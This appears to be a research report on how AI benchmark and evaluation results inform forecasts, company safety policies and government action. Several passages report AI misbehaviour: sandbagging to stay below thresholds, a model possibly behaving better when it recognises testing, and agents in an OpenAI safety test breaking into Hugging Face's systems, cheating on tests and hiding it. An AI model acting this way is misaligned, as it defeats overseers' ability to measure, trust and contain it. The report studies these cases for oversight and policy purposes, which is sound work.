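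The merged score is a good baseline for judging what a new measurement adds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an early version, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to predict METR's time horizons. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. Forecasters could therefore have guessed much of a new time-horizon measurement from cheaper tests. The 85% probably overstates how well the score predicts, since METR's data run from very weak models to very strong ones. Forecasters also couldn't have converted the score into hours without METR's early measurements of some models. Later measurements have mostly checked that conversion.

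The variation left after removing the general factor is small but has some structure. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component accounts for about half the variation, and the second is only borderline significant. Models that rank high on the second are good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and hard mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicts left-out scores much better, but it also includes human test-takers, who find puzzles easy and science questions hard, so the improvement doesn't show how much AI models differ from one another. Scores are available for only 6% of the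 combinations of test-taker and test, and the fit settled on one set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions about which test-takers should do better.

All these correlations describe past models. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately. If so, companies that specialise more could weaken the correlations, and a test that looks redundant today could become informative.

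### Measurements that agree least with the rest

Safety tests overlap with one another much less than capability tests do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often ranked models differently even from other tests with the same label.

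*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but second from last on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data. An official with only one of these scores would learn very little about the other risk.

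Some other abilities also seem partly independent of general capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites evidence that honesty doesn't correlate with general capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that creativity scores still share a strong common factor after adjusting for abstract reasoning. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three clinical tests of human cognition and found that the adapted tests correlated with standard benchmarks but also measured something distinct.

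However, a test labelled as a safety test may not add new information. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, yet Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Model rankings on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour are also predictable, because they correlate strongly, though negatively, with capability.

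How much a new benchmark adds can depend more on its scoring method than on its subject. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if an AI judge graded both than if both claimed to measure the same thing. A funder looking for independent evidence should therefore look for a different method as well as a different topic. There have been too few uplift trials and audits for this kind of statistical analysis, but METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down while benchmark scores were rising fast, which few people would have predicted from another benchmark.

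Low correlation can also mean that a test is noisy. A benchmark with random scores would correlate with nothing and look unique. To correct for this, a funder can run the test twice and estimate its reliability, the share of variation in scores that repeats. The new information is at most the reliability minus R². The most distinctive test in Navasardyan and Davtyan's set had a uniqueness (1 − R²) of 0.68, but if its reliability were 0.80, at most 0.48 would be new information.

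A pilot on existing models could show much of this before the funder pays for a full benchmark. Desai and colleagues have published their scores, so a builder could run a draft of the benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results. The pilot shouldn't be too small, because Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests with seven models, and it disappeared with 18.

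### Saturation and useful life

A benchmark also stops adding information when the best models all score about the same on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks, and rated a benchmark as more saturated the smaller the gap between first and fifth place was relative to the statistical error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

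To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions, and this choice heavily affects how many benchmarks count as saturated. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. Treating the test as 20 questions gives a saturation index of 0.79 out of 1, which they class as high. Using all 400 gives 0.01. The choice barely changes the order of the benchmarks, so the study is a better guide to which ones are most saturated than to how many are.

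*AI Benchmarks*, which summarises figures from the annual AI Index, reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at over 80% of METR's tasks. Such a high score puts a lower bound on a model's ability but almost no upper bound, and officials need an upper bound to rule out a danger.

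A benchmark becomes less precise well before scores reach 100%. In a simple model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI system's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. The simple model probably overstates the error near 100%.

A benchmark's useful life is the time between the first informative score and saturation. Suppose those are the dates on which the best model reaches 20% and 80%. With v for the number of ECI points the best models gain each year, the formula behind the index gives:

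useful life in months = 12 × 2.77 / (α × v)

Ho and colleagues estimate a pace of progress equivalent to roughly 13 ECI points a year. At that pace, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep curve (α = 0.21), would have a useful life of about 12 months. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a shallower curve (α = 0.08) and would last about 32 months. Both would last about half as long if the whole industry sped up as much as METR found Anthropic had.

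Time spent building a benchmark shortens its useful life. If the best model would score 20% when work begins and the builders need nine months, models gain about 10 points before release. A benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI would then have about three useful months left, and one as shallow as WeirdML would have about 23. Builders can start with harder tasks, but it's difficult to judge how much harder, because Ho and colleagues' method tends to overestimate the difficulty of a test that every model fails. They can also mix easy and hard tasks to make the curve shallower, but this leaves fewer questions at each level and makes scores noisier. ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, models can't have seen the answers in training. This removes one cause of early saturation.

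A benchmark can separate models but produce its result too late. If the regulator decides only once, a result that arrives afterwards has no value for that decision. With an even chance that the decision comes first, the value of the regulator's test falls from 4 to 2. Delay reduces the value less if the regulator can revise the choice. Suppose the harm and the cost of safeguards both build up evenly over two years. A result that arrives after six months can still affect the remaining eighteen, so it is worth 3. A funder should count only the months in which the benchmark separates the best models and somebody still has a choice to make.

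### Who already knows the answer

The counterfactual information from a measurement differs between audiences because each starts with different evidence. Developers test their models throughout training, often months before outsiders get access. If a company has already run the regulator's test in private and faces the same choice as the regulator, a public test with independent errors would add 4 for the regulator but only 0.24 for the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic probably also added less for Anthropic than for outsiders, since the company had already made a similar estimate in private.

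The regulator's gain also depends on what the company would have disclosed. If the company shared its result honestly, the regulator would have most of the information without the new measurement. But companies have reasons to be selective, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose which benchmark scores to publish. To limit the resulting bias in its index, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both favorable and unfavorable results.

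Suppose the company reports some of its positive results as negative, and the regulator knows roughly how often. The table compares a new outside test, whose errors are independent, with an outsider's exact rerun of the company's test.

| Positive results the company hides | Value of the company's report | Added by a new outside test | Added by an outside rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.24 | 0 |
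| Half | 2 | 2.12 | 2 |
| All | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When the regulator expects the company to hide half its positive results, an exact rerun is worth almost as much as a new test. The regulator gains 2 from rerunning a test that someone else has already designed, although the company learns nothing from it. A funder who judged proposals only by scientific novelty would reject the rerun.

Independence has this value only if the outsider tests the model the company uses. Eriksson and colleagues cite research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A company that wanted to stay below a capability threshold could supply a version set up to fail, and an honest outsider would then report the same false negative as the company. To prevent this, the outsider needs a way to check that it has been given the right model.

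## When test results change what AI companies do

If-then commitments should make an AI company more likely to act on a test result. For that to happen, a test has to produce a result, company staff have to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, the company's policy has to require an action, and the company has to take it.

Each step can fail. The result may come too late or be too imprecise to settle the question. Staff may decide that a worrying score doesn't count, which is easier if the policy doesn't specify one. Executives may change the required action before it applies, or the company may fail to take an action that its policy still requires. Suppose the judgement, the rule and the action each have an 80% chance of going as planned. The probability of use, which is the chance that all three do, is then about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A test worth 4 if everyone follows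 the rule is therefore worth about 2, provided that the company does what it would have done without the test if any of the three fails.

### Biology safeguards in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. In one test before the release, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with help from Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial couldn't measure how much the model would help a real attacker.

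At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that had reached certain capability thresholds or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be well below them. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so the safeguards applied by default. They included classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. The policy allowed Anthropic to release a model past the thresholds once the safeguards were in place.

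On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Sonnet 4 had raised scores in the same trial by a factor of only about 1.7. Anthropic therefore applied the same rule to two models with different test results and gave them different safeguards. This is the clearest case of a test affecting what a company did, although Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep extra filters off its cheaper model.

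The tests probably affected when the safeguards arrived more than whether they arrived. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model hadn't needed ASL-3, but that it had started work on the safeguards because it expected a model to need them soon. If the test results had been reassuring, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 and saved the new safeguards for a later model.

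A rule that requires safeguards by default also changes which tests are useful. Suppose a company must add safeguards unless it puts the probability of a dangerous capability below 3%. A negative result on the regulator's test from the earlier example lowers that probability from 20% to 5%. The company adds safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no decision value. To change the decision, the test would have to detect about 89% of capable models instead of 80%.

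OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. Its policy has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. *AI and Biological Risk*, an essay forecasting when AI will reach such levels, compares them with Anthropic's thresholds. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model. It classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use websites and run code, as High, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It released the agent with extra monitoring for biological content and bans for users who misused it. OpenAI had said a month earlier that it expected its next models to reach High, so a more reassuring test result would probably have only delayed these safeguards too.

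### A laboratory trial that changed no rule

The 2025 decisions relied heavily on written tests. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

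This is weak evidence against the view that AI models of that generation made novices much more dangerous. So few people finished that the trial would have missed a true doubling of the completion rate about 70% of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI raised success by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A company that must show its model is well below a threshold can't do so with an interval that includes a more than twofold gain.

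The trial doesn't seem to have changed any company's rules. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July doesn't cite it. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The policy provides for adding safeguards after an alarming result but has no procedure for removing them after a reassuring one. The trial came out nine months after the Opus 4 decision, and by then companies had already released stronger models. A funder who expects an uplift trial to find little effect has little reason to assign it much decision value through company policies like this one, even if the result would teach forecasters a lot.

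### From requirements to plans

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In the new version, it separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

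The table covers three of the four thresholds in the July version. The other concerns AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work.

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
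| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend similar safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same for well-funded attackers, probably with security against skilled state hackers |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Log all critical AI development, research better security, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI models themselves |

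Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those past the AI research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is the only company close to such a model. It would then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk and it hasn't matched them. Both promises depend on facts about rival companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

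The February change to Anthropic's rule greatly reduced the decision value of any test designed to trigger a pause. Previously, a funder could cite a rule requiring Anthropic to stop training if a result was bad enough. After the change, the same result would lead to a pause only if Anthropic chose to stop or could establish what its competitors were doing.

### Mythos Preview and the later biology judgements

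A test can also change a company's behaviour when no rule applies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's policy didn't require this restriction, since it has no threshold for hacking ability. Without evidence of that ability, Anthropic would presumably have sold access as it had for earlier models. The results mattered because they alarmed the people in charge, so a funder who counted only written commitments would have missed their value.

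In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", another model it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic wasn't slowing development more broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model off the market protects against outside misuse, but not against the risks of using it inside the company to speed up AI research.

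The biology judgements later that year had less effect. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons. It had used ASL-3 safeguards for such models since Opus 4, so the judgement continued an existing practice. In November, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

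The novel-weapons threshold is difficult to test directly. Anthropic reworded it in May 2026 and now asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A realistic trial would need teams with recent PhDs and millions of dollars. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would extend its existing safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers, but it lists much stronger security only as a recommendation for the industry. A funder should therefore value a test for this threshold by the difference those extra steps would make, not by the full harm of a novel weapon.

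Even a rule that stays in force can fail in practice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. For internal use and trusted users, the company's earlier rules allowed access controls and monitoring instead of the full safeguards, so whether the gap broke those rules depends on how closely Anthropic vetted and monitored the contractors. Either way, a funder who assumed that the classifiers covered every conversation would have overestimated what the 2025 tests achieved.

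### The threshold for accelerating AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the hardest to reduce to a test score. According to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it met if AI progress doubled in speed, under these conditions:

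- The company must "observe or expect" the doubling, measured against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

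If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold twice in 2026. Under the July revision, AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only keep progress from slowing down. For example, research might become so much harder that progress without AI would fall to half its old speed. If AI kept the speed constant, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's August risk report.

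Anthropic wrote in the public version of that report, as Brinsa quotes it, that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that calling it roughly two would have been more informative.

METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. These views are compatible, because an estimate of 1.97 is too close to the threshold of 2 to settle the question. METR's later estimate from Anthropic's index scores depended too heavily on modelling choices to settle it either, so more data of the same kind wouldn't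 have removed the need for judgement.

In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner compared the successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card reporting Mythos 5.2's abilities and risks, it had judged that this model hadn't met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

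A company has good reason to take its expectations into account, because benchmark trends measure models that already exist. If it waits for a clear trend, it will act after much of the acceleration has taken place. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a score. Anthropic didn't name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected, and it had METR leave forecasts for future models out of the public assessment.

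METR published its assessment five days before the announcement, and Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who concluded from it that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. This timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had the same data and had written three days before METR published that it might soon meet the threshold. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, since a company selling shares can be liable for leaving out important facts. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

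The immediate practical effect was small. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy calls for the measures in the last row of the table, but doesn't automatically require it to slow down. The stronger duties, including external review of heavily redacted risk reports and the two promises to delay, apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic had just judged that Mythos 5.2 wasn't one. However, its promise to delay as the leading company also covers a highly capable model that it will "imminently develop".

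Anthropic had already begun some of the work that crossing the threshold requires. METR was reviewing its risk reports, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. On 12 September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive had also called for the whole industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). So far, the finding has had much more forecast value than decision value inside the company.

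### What METR's reviews changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when it examined a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2025). It published four more reviews in 2026. Each time, it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but criticised the evidence or how Anthropic had presented it.

The sharpest disagreement concerned the February 2026 report on automated research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the tests of the model's ability to work autonomously were saturated, so Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a staff survey. METR had doubts about the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the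 risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no reports of the model automating any key field of research.

In a separate review of the same model's sabotage risk, METR worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Both reviews therefore drew on evidence that came too late to affect the release.

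In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted that the risk from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more data for the November review.

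These reviews most clearly affected Anthropic's documents. After METR commented on the two reports about Opus 4.6, Anthropic prepared revised versions, which METR also reviewed. METR had recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress, and the August report used them, though Anthropic may have planned to use them anyway.

The reviews have no formal power over releases. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the company's board and trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. A critical review can still influence employees, investors or officials. METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion also has some value, provided METR would have disagreed had the evidence been worse. METR publicly criticized the February report, which is some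 reason to think it would have.

### Whether companies release anyway

Sceptics argue that none of this gives test results much influence. They say companies release a model even after finding that it may have crossed a threshold, and change their rules when the rules become inconvenient. On this view, funding a better dangerous-capability evaluation would produce a more accurate warning, but the company would still ignore it.

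Anthropic's revisions to its safety commitments support part of this argument. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and operate independently into a checkpoint that calls for more testing. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post published on release day, criticised the company for weakening its promises as they came due.

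Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are plausible. It argued, for instance, that an attacker seeking help with a biological weapon is more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it with an insider's help. Tests specified years in advance may also be too easy by the time they are used. But a company can have a good reason for every revision and still end up with rules that rarely constrain it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes this point about the February 2026 rewrite, which came in the same month that Anthropic raised $30 billion. The essay accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and that nobody lied, but objects that the company dropped the commitment once keeping it became a disadvantage.

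In the biology cases, the companies did release their models anyway, but their 2025 policies allowed the release of a model past the threshold if it had certain safeguards. Both companies added safeguards before releasing, and a release alone didn't break a promise. The difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and the restricted release of Mythos Preview are evidence against the broader conclusion that test results change nothing.

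Mowshowitz's prediction in *Anthropic Risk Report* fits these cases better than either the official policies or the sceptical argument. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. Mythos Preview is a clear example of the second half, because its developer took precautions that no threshold required. The wording changes of 2026 are weaker evidence for the first half, because Anthropic eventually declared the AI research threshold met under the revised wording.

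How much the required action would harm the company's business seems to matter most. Classifiers and monitoring cost money and annoy some users, but the company can still sell the model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI adopted them without proof that they were necessary. A company that pauses could lose its position in the industry. None of these results led a company to stop training its models, and Anthropic removed its unconditional commitment to do so before any result had triggered it. The sceptics are therefore largely right about pauses but largely wrong about less disruptive safeguards. A funder can reasonably assume that a new test has a fair chance of changing how a company releases a model, but very little chance of making it stop building one.

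## When test results change what governments do

Governments rarely announce in advance what they will do when an AI model reaches a certain score. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell whether a measurement changed an official decision or only gave officials something to cite. Three tests help to tell these apart:

- Timing: did the decision come after the result, and soon enough for the result to have prompted it?
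- Stated reasons: does the bill, order or letter give the result as a reason?
- Substitutes: would officials have made the same decision on other evidence?

Only the substitutes test addresses what would have happened without the result, which nobody can observe directly. Timing and stated reasons are easier to check, but a decision can follow a result by coincidence, and politicians often cite evidence for things they already wanted to do. If a measurement raises the chance of a law from 30% to 35%, it deserves credit for only those five percentage points, even if the law cites it prominently.

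### The task-horizon trend and the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for advice on its AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) presented the task-horizon trend before METR had published the research behind it. METR wrote that AI would handle month-long tasks within five years if the trend continued. It also reported that AI systems matched the 37th percentile of human experts on RE-Bench, its test of AI research ability.

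METR recommended that the government help AI companies improve their security, lead the writing of standards for measuring dangerous abilities, and prepare possible rules on reporting and oversight. It also asked the government to measure how far the leading companies had automated their own research.

The plan came out four months later and called for the government's testing centre to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. That matches part of METR's advice, but the plan doesn't cite METR or the time horizon, and officials had other reasons to call for these evaluations. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had created the centre in November 2023, and that the Commerce Secretary gave it a national security role a month before the plan appeared. The submission passes the timing test and probably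 fails the other two.

Many people wanted the government to test models for weapons risks, so the inclusion of such testing in the plan is weak evidence of METR's influence. A federal programme to measure research automation would have been much stronger evidence, but the plan didn't include one. METR eventually made that measurement itself, at Anthropic in 2026, with the company's permission.

METR's *Updates* lists five written submissions to American agencies between June 2023 and March 2025. A group that writes to agencies this often could make its influence easier to check by including a specific request that nobody else is making.

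### Governments' own tests

The American testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements and gives the companies feedback. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, so a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act. A company might still fix a problem after hearing from the centre, but outsiders would have no record of this to apply the three tests to.

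The centre's public results are easier to trace. In June 2026 the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The same month, Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The senator's praise for the results did not stop the administration from ending their publication.

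The EU gives test results a more formal role. It published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and to report to the EU's AI Office. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and hold back or restrict a model that exceeds it. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet the AI Act duties it explains.

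Under the code, testing is the stated reason for a decision, and a company can't fully replace it with other evidence. But the code doesn't require any particular benchmark, so if a charity hadn't paid for one, companies could usually meet the duty with another. Outsiders can't easily check timing, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public sees summaries at most. An evaluator may have more influence by helping to decide which tests are good enough. METR, for example, gives the AI Office technical assistance.

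### The response to Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is the strongest example of a capability result influencing a government. Transformer cites a report that the national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries joined discussions of the White House's response. By early May, the administration was reportedly considering an executive action on cybersecurity and advance clearance for new models. A day after those reports, the testing centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

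The timing fits well with Mythos having prompted the change, but the stated reasons support this less clearly. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it attributed the new terms to the Commerce Secretary's directives and the 2025 Action Plan. Officials may have considered Mythos without saying so in writing.

Officials could hardly have reacted to the model's hacking ability without evidence of it, but Anthropic had produced that evidence for its own purposes. It had also withheld a product it could have sold, a decision officials could understand without reading any scores. Both were substitutes for outside testing, so although Anthropic's measurement probably had a large effect, one more outside benchmark that month would probably have had very little.

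The policy that followed was mostly voluntary. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the White House preferred the industry to police itself. One official told Curi that worried companies "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

### Bills, letters and hearings after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI safety test. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

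Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would cover an AI system if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Neither condition depends on a capability test. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day.

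The bill would not have covered the breach that preceded it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The testing exclusion may be deliberate, since companies might test less if every alarming result counted as an incident. But the mismatch also suggests that the breach influenced when the sponsors introduced the bill more than what they wrote in it.

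The FRONTIER Act is a broader bill on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released an earlier draft in June, a month before the breach. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containment, meaning ways to stop models from escaping a test, and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, presents the proposed addition as a response to the breach.

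That month, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked their leaders to advance AI legislation immediately. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), they cited incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, and pointed out that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice the breach. They concluded that Congress couldn't rely on the companies' testing or on "self-selected public reporting". The House then recessed through the November elections.

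Senators cited the breach too. At a hearing the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Maria Cantwell used the breach to argue for stronger federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote in September that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. They wanted a vote on their 2025 bill, which would set up a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Outside Congress, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the breach a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also pointed to rogue agents.

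By the end of November, neither House bill had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee. Trahan had published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep their own stricter laws, but had not released the new text. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the end of the year. His chances may improve in January, when Democrats will control the House and he will join their leadership.

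### METR and Apollo at the Senate

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI". METR and Redwood Research had investigated the breach, and Painter told senators how the agents had cheated on their tests and tried to hide it. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing. He called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what models can do, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

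Other witnesses presented measurements and forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he reports that Claude could make a small model's training code run 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and warns that such research would involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face.

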